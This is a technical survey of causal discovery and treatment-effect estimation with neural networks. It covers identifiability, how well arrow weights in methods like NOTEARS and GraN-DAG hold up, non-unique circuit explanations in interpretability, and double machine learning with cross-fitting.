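The triangle example is a location-scale model in both directions, since Y = X + (1 − X)N and X = Y·N′. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only variables with unbounded ranges. *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery* (2022) describes a similar case. An additive-noise model doesn't fit the triangle in either direction, because the spread of each variable depends on the other.

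A model family that is too narrow can also point to the wrong causal direction. In one dataset simulated by Immer and colleagues, the spread of the effect varied with the cause. Additive-noise models fitted almost equally well in both directions, with a log-likelihood difference of about 0.001 in favour of the wrong one. Location-scale models favoured the right direction by about 0.155. Immer and colleagues prove that one of their estimators finds the right direction with enough data, but its basis functions must be correctly chosen in advance. Their neural version did better on benchmarks but has no such guarantee, because it is over-parameterised.

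### Choosing the graph with the fewest arrows

If the mechanisms are linear with normal noise, a method can still rank simpler graphs higher. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (Deng, Bello and colleagues, 2024) studies a score that combines the likelihood, the usual measure of fit, with a penalty for arrows.

Suppose the true graph is the chain X → Y → Z. Each of the six orderings of the variables gives a linear model that fits perfectly. The two orderings with Y last need three arrows, because X and Z are dependent and both help to predict Y. The other four need only two and give the two chains and the fork. These three graphs have the best penalised score and make up the Markov equivalence class.

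Deng and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the best-scoring models are exactly those with the fewest arrows among all models that fit the distribution, provided the penalty is weak enough. The graphs of these models form the Markov equivalence class of the true graph if faithfulness holds. If it fails, the sparsest graph can be wrong. In the example with cancelling paths, the true graph has three arrows and the collider has two, so the method returns the collider.

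The result extends to nonlinear models, including some in which the weights are not unique but the graph is. But for their differentiable penalty, Deng and colleagues assume that only finitely many parameter settings give the same distribution. ReLU networks violate this assumption because their neurons can be rescaled in infinitely many ways without changing the network's output. A penalty that counts arrows directly doesn't need the assumption, but gradient descent can't optimise it. Deng and colleagues define a network's arrows from its weights, which the next section examines.

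Many earlier methods measured fit by squared error, which makes the learned graph depend on the variables' units. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and each has variance 1. Under X → Y, the unexplained variances are 1 for X and 1 for Y, a total of 2. Under Y → X, they are 2 for Y and 0.5 for X, a total of 2.5, so X → Y fits better. Multiplying X by 10 changes the totals to 101 and 52, so Y → X fits better. The likelihood instead depends on the product of the unexplained variances, which is the same for both directions in any units.

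Squared error gives the right answer in the original units because both noise terms have the same variance. Peters and colleagues cite a proof that linear models with normal noise are identifiable if the noise variances are equal. They add that this assumption often makes little sense, because changing the units of one variable breaks it.

### Neural methods on small graphs

Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, measured how well neural networks can recover a causal graph from a finite sample. They generated 90 datasets from random graphs with five variables and about five arrows, using small random networks with additive normal noise as the mechanisms. For every variable and every possible set of direct causes, they trained separate networks with the same architecture as the true mechanisms. They then scored every possible graph by likelihood with a penalty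 for arrows, so an incomplete search could not cause errors.

Even so, this procedure found the right Markov equivalence class for only 26 datasets with 250 observations each, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. In a closer look at ten datasets with 800 observations each, an average of 45.5 wrong graphs per dataset scored significantly better than the best graph in the true class. With 8,000 observations, the average fell to 1.3, but one dataset still had 11.

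When mechanisms are nonlinear and have additive normal noise, the distribution can, in theory, determine the exact graph. The main obstacle here was therefore estimating the distribution from finite data, rather than inferring the causal model from the distribution.

Olko and colleagues trace the difficulty to near-violations of faithfulness. Exact cancellation is improbable, but some of the dependences a graph implies may be very weak. In sparse random graphs with six variables, only about half of the distributions had all of these correlations above 0.03, and only a fifth had them all above 0.1. The standard error of an estimated correlation near zero is about 1/√n with n observations, so it takes about 4,400 observations to put a true correlation of 0.03 two standard errors from zero. Datasets that needed 8,000 observations all had an estimated threshold below 0.05.

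Olko and colleagues also tested four practical methods, which don't train a separate network for every set of causes. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and 1 is perfect. DiBS did best on five-variable graphs, scoring 0.85, but it scored 0.23 on 30-variable graphs, where the best score was 0.73. DiBS barely improved after about 800 observations, and another method stopped improving after 250. They conclude that all the methods get more than half of the edges wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.85. Their call for a different approach also relies on results from randomly generated networks, and real mechanisms may produce stronger dependences.

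### When the assumptions are false

Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, ran 12 methods more than 70,000 times on simulated data that violated the methods' assumptions in eight ways. The table shows results for two of the methods on linear data with ten variables and 2,000 observations. NOTEARS fits a weighted graph by using gradients to minimise squared error, and PC uses conditional independence tests. Each number is the average count of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to get the true graph. Random graphs scored between 25 and 29.

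| Data | NOTEARS | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of NOTEARS hold | 1.5 | 12.4 |
| Missing values | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| Cancelling paths | 2.7 | 13.9 |
| Two sources with different noise variances | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Hidden confounders | 8.5 | 18.1 |
| Observations that depend on earlier ones | 12.2 | 14.5 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 19.4 |
| All variables rescaled to variance 1 | 18.0 | 12.4 |
| Nonlinear mechanisms | 19.0 | 17.1 |

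Yi and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are robust except to rescaling. This is true only relative to other methods, since hidden confounders and measurement error multiplied the errors of NOTEARS by six to eight. The comparison also favours NOTEARS because all noise terms in the basic linear data had equal variance. Rescaling removes this advantage without changing any causal relation, and the errors rise from 1.5 to 18. The study also used the best settings of each method for each dataset, which nobody could choose in practice without knowing the true graph.

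The likelihood score of Deng and colleagues largely avoids the problem with rescaling. In their experiments, rescaling did not affect its results on graphs with ten variables and made them slightly worse on graphs with 50, where optimisation is harder.

CAM, a method that fits additive-noise models, averaged 4.7 errors on nonlinear data both before and after rescaling. It averaged 17.8 errors on linear data with normal noise, as we might expect from the exception to the additive-noise theorem.

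PC relies on tests of conditional independence. *Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) points out that these tests become unreliable when they condition on many variables, and its method never conditions on more than one.

### Are the restrictions just convenient?

Koopmans and Reiersol warned against choosing assumptions to make an interesting quantity identifiable, which seems to apply here. Additive noise is a convenient assumption, but few fields have a theory that implies it.

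Data can contradict the assumption. Hoyer and colleagues regress Y on X, compute the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y) and test whether they are independent of X. They repeat this with X and Y swapped. One direction, both or neither may pass the test. The table gives the test's p-values on real data. A small p-value is evidence against the model.

| Proposed cause and effect | Forward | Reverse |
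|---|---|---|
| Length of a geyser eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wait before a geyser eruption → length of that eruption | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Age of a shellfish → length of its shell | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Altitude of a weather station → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

In the second row the test rejects both directions, so the method doesn't always return an answer when two variables are related. The last row is less clear than it looks, because the test also rejects the correct model at the 2 per cent threshold that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations.

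Even if an additive model fits only from X to Y, this doesn't prove that X causes Y, because the two-direction construction still supplies a mechanism by which Y causes X. That alternative is less plausible, though not excluded, because its mechanism would have to match the particular distribution of Y by coincidence. If that distribution changed while the mechanism stayed the same, the additive form would generally disappear. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) uses actual changes of distribution to avoid most restrictions on the mechanism, as a later section explains.

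A flexible network can also overfit, which Hoyer and colleagues warn may lead the test to accept false models. In the extreme case, the network interpolates the data, so all its residuals are zero. Zeros are independent of everything, so the test would accept both directions. Computing the residuals on held-out data avoids this.

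## Can causal structure be read from a network's weights?

Many neural methods for causal discovery infer causal graphs from the weights of trained networks, so they can infer different graphs from networks that compute the same function. Measures that depend only on the function avoid this problem, but they don't help researchers who want to know how a network produces its outputs, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

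### From weights to arrows

*Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (Zheng, Dan and colleagues, 2019) extends the linear method NOTEARS to nonlinear mechanisms. The extended version, NOTEARS-MLP, trains one network for each variable to predict it from all the others. In the network for Y, X cannot affect the prediction if all the weights from X to the first hidden layer are zero. The method therefore gives the arrow X → Y a weight equal to the norm of these weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

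For d variables, the arrow weights form a d × d matrix W, and training has to satisfy

tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

Here W∘W is W with every entry squared, exp is the matrix exponential, which adds up the powers of a matrix, and tr sums the diagonal. A variable's diagonal entry in the kth power of W∘W is positive exactly when a route of k arrows leads from that variable back to itself, so the left side is zero only if the graph has no cycles. With two variables and arrow weights a and b in opposite directions, the left side equals a²b² plus higher powers of ab, so a or b must be zero.

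Training rarely makes weights exactly zero, so these methods delete every arrow whose weight is below a cut-off. The original NOTEARS uses a default cut-off of 0.3.

GraN-DAG, from *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019), uses the weights of all layers. It multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output, then adds up the products to get the arrow's weight. The acyclicity constraint is the same but without the squaring, because the products are never negative. The cut-off during training is 10⁻⁴.

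### Pushing an arrow below the cut-off

Suppose the network for Y computes 2·max(0, x) with a first-layer weight of 1. NOTEARS-MLP with a cut-off of 0.3 would keep the arrow X → Y. If we multiply the first-layer weight by 0.1 and the next layer's weight by 10, the network becomes 20·max(0, 0.1x). This is the same function, but the method now deletes the arrow because its weight is 0.1. Rescaling can also make the method keep an arrow when Y hardly depends on X. For example, 0.001·max(0, x) hardly changes with x, but its first-layer weight is 1, so the method keeps the arrow.

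In a ReLU network of any depth, we can give an input's first-layer weights any positive norm without changing the network's function, unless those weights are all zero. Waxman, Butler and Djurić (2024) prove this in *DAGMA-DCE*.

Rescaling also weakens the acyclicity constraint, which computers can satisfy only approximately. If X and Y depend strongly on each other, but both first-layer weights have shrunk to 0.001, the left side of the constraint is about 10⁻¹², which is within the tolerance of 10⁻⁸ that Lachapelle and colleagues use for GraN-DAG.

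NOTEARS-MLP's experiments used sigmoid units, which are smooth S-shaped functions between 0 and 1. Rescaling the weights of such units does not preserve the network's function exactly. Because a sigmoid is a stretched and shifted tanh, Sussmann's theorem implies that, in a network with one hidden layer and no surplus neurons, only reordering neurons and flipping signs preserve the function. Neither changes the norm of an input's weights, so the arrow weights are in principle identifiable from the function.

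They are not stable, though. A sigmoid σ is almost a straight line near zero, so 40·(σ(0.1x) − 0.5) differs from x by less than 0.001 for x between −1 and 1. No realistic dataset would distinguish the two functions, and the first-layer weight of 0.1 is below the cut-off. Curved functions are harder to imitate this way. A pair of sigmoid neurons with first-layer weights of ±0.1 needs outgoing weights of about 1,000 or more to approximate x².

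### Penalties that fix the scale

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which can determine their scale. Zheng and colleagues give one version of their objective that penalises only the first layer and another that penalises all weights. With a first-layer penalty, a ReLU network has no best setting of the weights, because shrinking the first layer and enlarging the next to compensate always lowers the penalty without changing the fit.

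A penalty on the absolute values of all weights fixes the scale. For 2·max(0, x), the incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 2, and their sum is smallest when both are √2. The arrow's weight is then the square root of the slope, so a cut-off of 0.3 removes slopes below 0.09. This rule is usable, but it results from the choice of penalty.

Under stronger conditions, one can tell from the first-layer weights which inputs the true function depends on. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, fit a network twice. The first fit penalises the norm of each input's first-layer weights. The second divides each input's penalty by a power of its norm from the first fit, so inputs whose weights were nearly zero get a very large penalty. As the amount of data grows, the probability that this procedure keeps exactly the relevant inputs approaches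 1.

The proof requires activation functions with convergent power series, such as tanh, so it excludes ReLU. It also confines all weights to a fixed range, which prevents the outgoing weights from growing without limit to compensate for a shrinking first layer. The inputs must be able to take every combination of values in some region, which rules out the earlier example where a core input c and a spurious input s always agree. The theorem concerns only prediction. A variable's effects can help predict it, so selecting the useful inputs doesn't by itself select the causes.

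### Path products and cancelling neurons

Path products avoid the rescaling problem because rescaling doesn't change them. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) illustrates this with the one-neuron network u·max(0, vx + w), whose path products are uv and uw. Large networks have too many paths to list, about 10⁵³ in the image classifier ResNet-18, but GraN-DAG multiplies the layers' matrices of absolute weights, which sums the absolute path products without listing the paths.

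Surplus neurons can still make an input appear to affect the output when it doesn't. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x), and their outgoing weights are 100 and −100. Their contributions cancel, so the output doesn't depend on x. But the first-layer norm is √2, and the absolute values of the path products add up to 200.

Keeping the signs of the path products would give the right answer here, since 100 − 100 = 0. But it would fail for max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. Its signed path products are 1 and −1, which sum to zero even though the function depends on x.

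A network therefore ignores any input whose first-layer weights are all zero, but it may also ignore an input with non-zero weights if their effects cancel. Waxman and colleagues overlook this cancellation and treat having zero weights for an input as equivalent to ignoring it. Zheng and colleagues prove the weaker claim that any function that ignores an input can be computed by a network whose first-layer weights for that input are all zero. Replacing the weights with zeros lowers any penalty on them, so a perfectly optimised network with such a penalty would contain no cancelling pairs of this kind, although real training doesn't guarantee this.

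Lachapelle and colleagues point out that paths can cancel, and that a neuron can be constant over the whole range of the data. GraN-DAG therefore ranks arrows by derivatives instead of path products when it has to delete some to break the remaining cycles, which gave better results.

Their experiments also show how much the graph depends on the steps taken after training. The table gives averages over ten simulated datasets with 50 variables and about 50 true arrows. The last column is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph would give a wrong intervention effect.

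| How GraN-DAG selects arrows | Wrong arrows | Wrong intervention effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 10⁻⁴ | 1,086.8 | 31.6 |
| Cut-off of 0.3 | 29.4 | 85.6 |
| Cut-off of 10⁻⁴, then significance tests | 11.8 | 39.7 |
| The same, with likely causes preselected | 6.1 | 29.3 |

An acyclic graph with 50 variables has at most 1,225 arrows, so the low cut-off kept nearly every possible arrow. Lachapelle and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since an extra input can always improve the fit to the training data a little. The extra arrows added few errors to the intervention effects because the variables were mostly in the right order. The higher cut-off removed most of the extra arrows but nearly tripled the number of wrong effects, presumably because it removed true arrows too.

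### Measuring the function instead

A measure that depends only on the function gives the same result for all equivalent weights. Zheng and colleagues start from such a measure, the size of the partial derivative ∂f/∂x over all possible inputs, before replacing it with first-layer norms for convenience. Over an unlimited range, however, this size is infinite even for a straight line. Waxman and colleagues instead average over the data:

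arrow weight = √(average of (∂f/∂x)²).

The table compares the three measures, assuming that x is positive in a quarter of the data and never exceeds 3.

| Network | First-layer norm | Sum of path products | Derivative measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·max(0, x) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 20·max(0, 0.1x) | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100·max(0, x) − 100·max(0, x) | 1.41 | 200 | 0 |
| max(0, x − 10) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For a linear mechanism, the derivative measure equals the absolute value of the coefficient. An expert can therefore set the cut-off at the smallest effect worth including, although this value depends on the variables' units. The measure does not suit discrete variables, because a network's slope between two categories is arbitrary.

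Waxman and colleagues tested the derivative-based version on a simulated linear system with ten variables. It found the exact graph, and its arrow weights were much closer to the true coefficients than those of DAGMA, a faster method related to NOTEARS-MLP that also uses first-layer norms. DAGMA found the right graph apart from one extra arrow, but its weights did not match the coefficients. On nonlinear data, the rank correlation between the two methods' arrow weights was only 0.53 for one type of mechanism and 0.74 for another. The methods train separate networks, so some of this disagreement may come from different fits.

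But a derivative describes the fitted function, which finite data may not determine. In the example with c and s, the predictor t·c + (1 − t)·s has derivatives t and 1 − t, so the arrow weights depend on which exact fit training produces. At t = 1/2, both inputs look like equally strong causes.

Even the right function may not describe causes. In the first section's model with a hidden confounder, the derivative measure would be 0.5 although X has no effect on Y. Waxman and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the graph is identifiable, as do Lachapelle and colleagues in their proof that GraN-DAG's best solution has the right graph. The derivative measure addresses the problem that different weights can give the same function, but not the problems of hidden confounders and unidentifiable graphs.

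### The mechanism inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network uses and which of its parts carry out each step. The causal system they study is the network itself. They know all its weights and can change any neuron's output to see what happens, so hidden confounding and lack of data are not obstacles. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that explanations can still be far from unique.

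They trained a small network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every possible circuit (a part of the network that connects inputs to outputs). They searched for explanations in two ways.

In one search, Méloux and colleagues first looked for perfect circuits, meaning those that still computed XOR after everything else was removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, consistent with the neurons' actual outputs, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit.

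A single neuron can act as different logic gates depending on how we interpret its output. If a neuron computes max(0, A + B) for binary inputs A and B, its output is 0 when both are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count outputs above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only outputs above 1.5.

The other search started with two candidate algorithms. For each one, Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithm's intermediate results. They replaced these neurons' outputs with the outputs the same neurons gave for a different input, and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 mappings onto the network, not counting mappings that could be simplified.

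In these totals, two circuits count as different if they differ by one connection, and two explanations count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. The totals therefore don't represent thousands of unrelated algorithms, but two different algorithms did pass the same causal test in the same network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

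Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because less of the network was free to vary. The number kept falling up to four gates and did not change significantly beyond that.

All these networks are tiny, but Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

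### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics are a precedent from physics, since they describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

The reply is convincing for any question that has the same answer under every valid explanation. The same rule makes some functions of the weights identifiable even when the weights themselves are not unique. The reply is less convincing if someone wants to remove a behaviour by editing the neurons responsible, because those neurons differ from one explanation to another.

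In these experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including by giving a causal reason for any part it leaves out.

### When different circuits count as the same

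Some of the variety may come from the search rather than the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so the right answer after A B C D … A B C is D. The researchers varied how common the symbols were in the models' training data and searched for circuits with an automated method that removes unimportant connections. Three runs for each model under each of five frequency conditions gave 75 circuits.

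The circuits differed between rare and common symbols, but this probably doesn't mean that the models use separate mechanisms for them. Connections found only for one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and in the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within one band also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from an equivalence class of circuits that do the same job.

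To check that the analysis could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct tests showed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the analysis detected the difference. For the copying task, the analysis could have missed very small differences between bands, and it did not examine individual features inside a component.

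The result also depends on how strictly researchers evaluate a circuit. They commonly keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes treating two algorithmic interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Its test creates variants of two networks by altering components that don't affect the behaviour being explained, then checks whether each variant's internal activity is closer to its own original's or to the other network's. The score is 1 if the variants are equally likely to be closer to either, and 0 if they are always closer to their own original. The comparison allows for linear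 transformations, so reordering or rescaling neurons doesn't affect the score.

The first test used networks built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted its elements. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

They then compared Pythia models with versions of GPT-2, an older language model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high.

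The test can show that two networks probably share an algorithm even if no one knows what the algorithm is, so a small model could stand in for a large one. But for the language models, Sun and Toneva used published circuits to decide which components they could safely alter. If those circuits are only one choice among many, a different choice could change the scores.

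## When do treatment-effect estimates survive non-unique weights?

Weight symmetries can't change a treatment effect computed from a network's outputs. But the effect is ambiguous if calculating it requires outputs that the data don't determine, such as the predicted result of treating people who never receive the treatment.

### The adjustment formula

Let T be 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for everyone else. Each person has an outcome Y(1) with the treatment and an outcome Y(0) without it, but we observe only one of the two. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole population. The conditional average treatment effect, τ(x), is the mean of this difference among people whose covariates X, such as age and medical history, have the value x.

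*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the two usual assumptions for estimating treatment effects without an experiment. Unconfoundedness means that treatment is as good as random among people with the same covariates X, so X must include all confounders. Overlap means that every kind of person has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it.

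Let μ(t, x) be the average observed outcome among people with T = t and X = x. The effect then follows in three steps:

1. Among people with covariates x, those who receive the treatment are a random sample, so the mean of Y(1) for the whole group is μ(1, x). Overlap ensures that the sample isn't empty.
2. For the same reason, the mean of Y(0) is μ(0, x), so τ(x) = μ(1, x) − μ(0, x).
3. Averaging over the population gives the adjustment formula, E[μ(1, X) − μ(0, X)].

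For example, suppose half of all patients have a mild illness and half a severe one. Doctors treat 20 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the severe ones. On a health scale where higher is better, mild cases average 10 with treatment and 8 without, and severe cases average 4 with treatment and 2 without. Treated patients average 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 and untreated patients average 6.8, so the treatment looks harmful. The adjustment formula weights mild and severe cases equally, as in the population, and gives the right answer, 7 − 5 = 2.

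μ is a nuisance function because we estimate it only to compute the effect. The formula uses only the values of μ, so equivalent weights give the same estimate. If X lacks a confounder, the formula is wrong no matter how well the network fits, and in general the data give only bounds on the effect.

### People who are never treated

Suppose 20 per cent of people never receive the treatment, perhaps because doctors consider it too risky for them. The data then contain no information about μ(1, x) for these people, and a larger sample from the same source wouldn't contain any either. A network trained on the other 80 per cent still returns a prediction for them. If two networks fit the data equally well but differ by 5 in that prediction, their estimates of the average effect differ by 0.2 × 5 = 1.

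The average effect among people who received the treatment may still have a unique value. It requires only that each of them has untreated counterparts, as Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* The 20 per cent who are never treated are not part of this average.

Overlap can also hold in theory but be nearly useless in practice. If doctors treat one in a thousand of these people, who make up a fifth of the population, the average effect is still identifiable. But a sample of 10,000 will include only about two of them who were treated, which is too few to estimate the group's outcome under treatment reliably.

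### Double machine learning

With overlap and enough data, μ is unique. With a finite sample, a flexible network's estimate of μ can still be far from the true function, and the errors may not cancel when we average over people. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) introduced double machine learning, which makes the estimated effect less sensitive to these errors.

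It uses a second nuisance function, the propensity score π(x), which is the probability that a person with covariates x receives the treatment. Writing estimates with hats, we compute the following doubly robust score for each person and average it over the sample:

μ̂(1, X) − μ̂(0, X) + T·(Y − μ̂(1, X))/π̂(X) − (1 − T)·(Y − μ̂(0, X))/(1 − π̂(X)).

The first two terms are the adjustment formula. The remaining terms use the residuals to correct it. Dividing by π̂ gives more weight to the residuals of treated people who had a small chance of treatment, because each of them represents many untreated people.

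Suppose that for the mild cases above, a network predicts a treated outcome of 12 instead of 10. If the estimated propensity score is the correct 0.2, the average correction is 0.2 × (10 − 12)/0.2 = −2, which removes the error completely. If it is 0.25, the correction is −1.6 and an error of 0.4 remains. In general, the remaining error in the treated outcome at covariates x is

(π̂ − π)(μ̂ − μ)/π̂,

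and a similar expression holds for the untreated outcome. The bias is therefore a product of two errors, and it vanishes if either estimate is right.

The product of two small errors is smaller than either one, so both networks' errors can shrink fairly slowly as the sample grows. The standard error of an average over n observations is proportional to 1/√n. If both nuisance errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than 1/√n and becomes negligible next to the standard error. At 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01.

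Ahrens and colleagues warn that this requirement is demanding. No known method meets it for an arbitrary function of many covariates, and guarantees for particular methods often don't cover their default settings. They reanalysed data from an online labour market to estimate how much faster jobs are filled when they pay more. Reasonable choices of learning algorithm led to substantially different estimates.

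### Why interpolating networks need cross-fitting

If a network for μ interpolates its training data, the residual Y − μ̂ is zero for every person in that data, so the correction terms are zero and the score reduces to the uncorrected adjustment formula. In the example, the erroneous 12 would remain 12 even if we knew the propensity scores exactly. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the same reason for using separate data: residuals from the training data may be too small to correct the bias.

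Cross-fitting restores the correction:

1. Divide the sample at random into, say, five parts.
2. Train both nuisance networks on four parts and compute the score for each person in the fifth.
3. Repeat this until each part has been the fifth once, then average all the scores.

Every residual now comes from a network that has never seen the person in question.

Even slight overfitting can bias the estimated effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues consider the model Y = θT + g(X) + noise, where θ is the effect of the treatment T. They subtract an estimate of g(X) from Y and relate the remainder to the part of T that X doesn't predict. Suppose the estimate of g is perfect except that it absorbs a small share of each training person's Y − g(X). The remainder shrinks by that share, and so does the estimated effect. In their example, the share falls as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard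 error. With 10,000 observations, the share could be 2.5 per cent. If θ is 1 and the unexplained parts of T and Y each have variance 1, the bias is 0.025 and the standard error is 0.01. A network that interpolates the training data absorbs all of Y − g(X), so the estimated effect is zero.

*Machine learning for causal inference* (Zivich and Breskin, 2020) measured the benefit of cross-fitting in a simulated study of statins and heart disease with 3,000 patients, using an ensemble of learning algorithms that included a small neural network. Without cross-fitting, the 95 per cent confidence intervals from two doubly robust methods contained the true effect in only 91.1 and 89.5 per cent of 2,000 simulations. Coverage rose to 95.6 and 95.0 per cent with a version of cross-fitting that also trains the two nuisance models on different parts of the data.

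The estimate also depends on how the sample is randomly divided. For one simulated dataset, different divisions gave estimates between −0.15 and −0.08. Zivich and Breskin therefore took the median over 100 divisions and included the variation between them in the confidence interval.

Weckstein and colleagues tested newer methods, including TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a new dataset as input and makes predictions without changing its weights. In the harder of two simulations with four confounders, the methods received only nonlinear transformations of the confounders. The table shows results for 1,200 observations, averaged over 200 datasets.

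| Method for the nuisance functions | Bias with cross-fitting | Coverage of 95% intervals without cross-fitting | Coverage with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 6% | 86% | 93% |
| Ensemble of flexible methods | 12% | 44% | 69% |
| Random forest | 19% | 14% | 47% |
| Linear and logistic regression | 30% | 5% | 5% |

Cross-fitting prevents a method from using its own training residuals, but it doesn't correct a method that estimates the wrong function, as the regressions in the bottom row do. A common check would have missed their failure because, after weighting by the estimated propensity scores, the treated and untreated groups looked similar on the observed covariates even though they still differed on the real confounders.

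TabPFN can also overfit, although its weights are fixed. With 200 observations and no cross-fitting, it ranked a random treated person above a random untreated one about 96 per cent of the time for people in the data it was given, and about 71 per cent of the time for people outside it. In the extreme case, a propensity model that memorises the data returns 1 for everyone treated and 0 for everyone else. Each residual then gets a weight of 1, whereas a treated mild case in the example should get a weight of 5. Cross-fitting raised TabPFN's coverage at this sample size by 41.5 percentage points in the harder simulation.

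### When interpolation does little harm

An interpolating network still has to predict well for new people, because cross-fitting doesn't fix a bad predictor. It can do so even when the training outcomes are noisy, which researchers call benign overfitting. The theory for treatment effects mainly covers linear models with more coefficients than observations, where many solutions fit the data exactly and the estimator uses the one with the smallest norm.

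*Benign-Overfitting in Conditional Average Treatment Effect Prediction with Linear Regression* (Kato and Imaizumi, 2022) compares two ways to estimate conditional effects with such models. The first fits separate regressions to the treated and untreated people and subtracts their predictions. The second, inverse-probability weighting, replaces each outcome Y with Y/π(x) for treated people and −Y/(1 − π(x)) for untreated people, then fits a single regression. In the example, a mild case is treated with probability 0.2, which gives a transformed outcome of 10/0.2 = 50, and untreated with probability 0.8, which gives −8/0.8 = −10. The mean is 10 − 8 = 2, the correct effect.

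Both methods need covariates that vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. An interpolating model can then spread the noise over the weak directions, where it hardly affects predictions for new people. If overlap and unconfoundedness also hold and we know the true propensity scores, the average error of inverse-probability weighting goes to zero as the sample grows. This result does not apply to the people in the training data, for whom the model reproduces values like 50 and −10.

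Separate regressions also require the covariates to have the same pattern of variances and correlations in each treatment group as in the population, up to a constant factor. Random assignment guarantees this, but treatment that depends on the covariates generally doesn't. Kato and Imaizumi conclude that separate regressions then fail, but their theorem shows only that an upper bound on the error doesn't go to zero, and their lower bound is too loose to prove failure. Both methods work when there are fewer coefficients than observations.

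The theorem for weighting doesn't cover estimated propensity scores, which we would have to use in an observational study. Kato and Imaizumi add that doubly robust methods are subject to the difficulties of whichever nuisance estimates they use.

### The coefficient on treatment

Many researchers read the effect from the coefficient on T in a regression. This is riskier than using predictions, because in an over-parameterised regression the coefficient depends on which exact fit we choose. *Benign Overfitting Beyond Prediction* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) recommends minimising only the size of the coefficients on the covariates and leaving the one on T unpenalised.

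To see why, suppose 100 people receive a treatment and have Y = 2, and everyone else has Y = 0. Let each person's covariates form a vector of squared length 1,000, at right angles to everyone else's. The covariates alone could fit all the outcomes. If the coefficient on T is b, the covariates have to supply the remaining 2 − b for each treated person, and the smallest possible sum of all squared coefficients is

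b² + 100·(2 − b)²/1,000.

The squared norm is lowest at b = 0.18, so the ordinary minimum-norm solution attributes most of the difference to the covariates. Without the b² term, the minimum is at b = 2. But such data are compatible with any value of b, so the estimate of 2 still depends on assuming that small covariate coefficients are more plausible.

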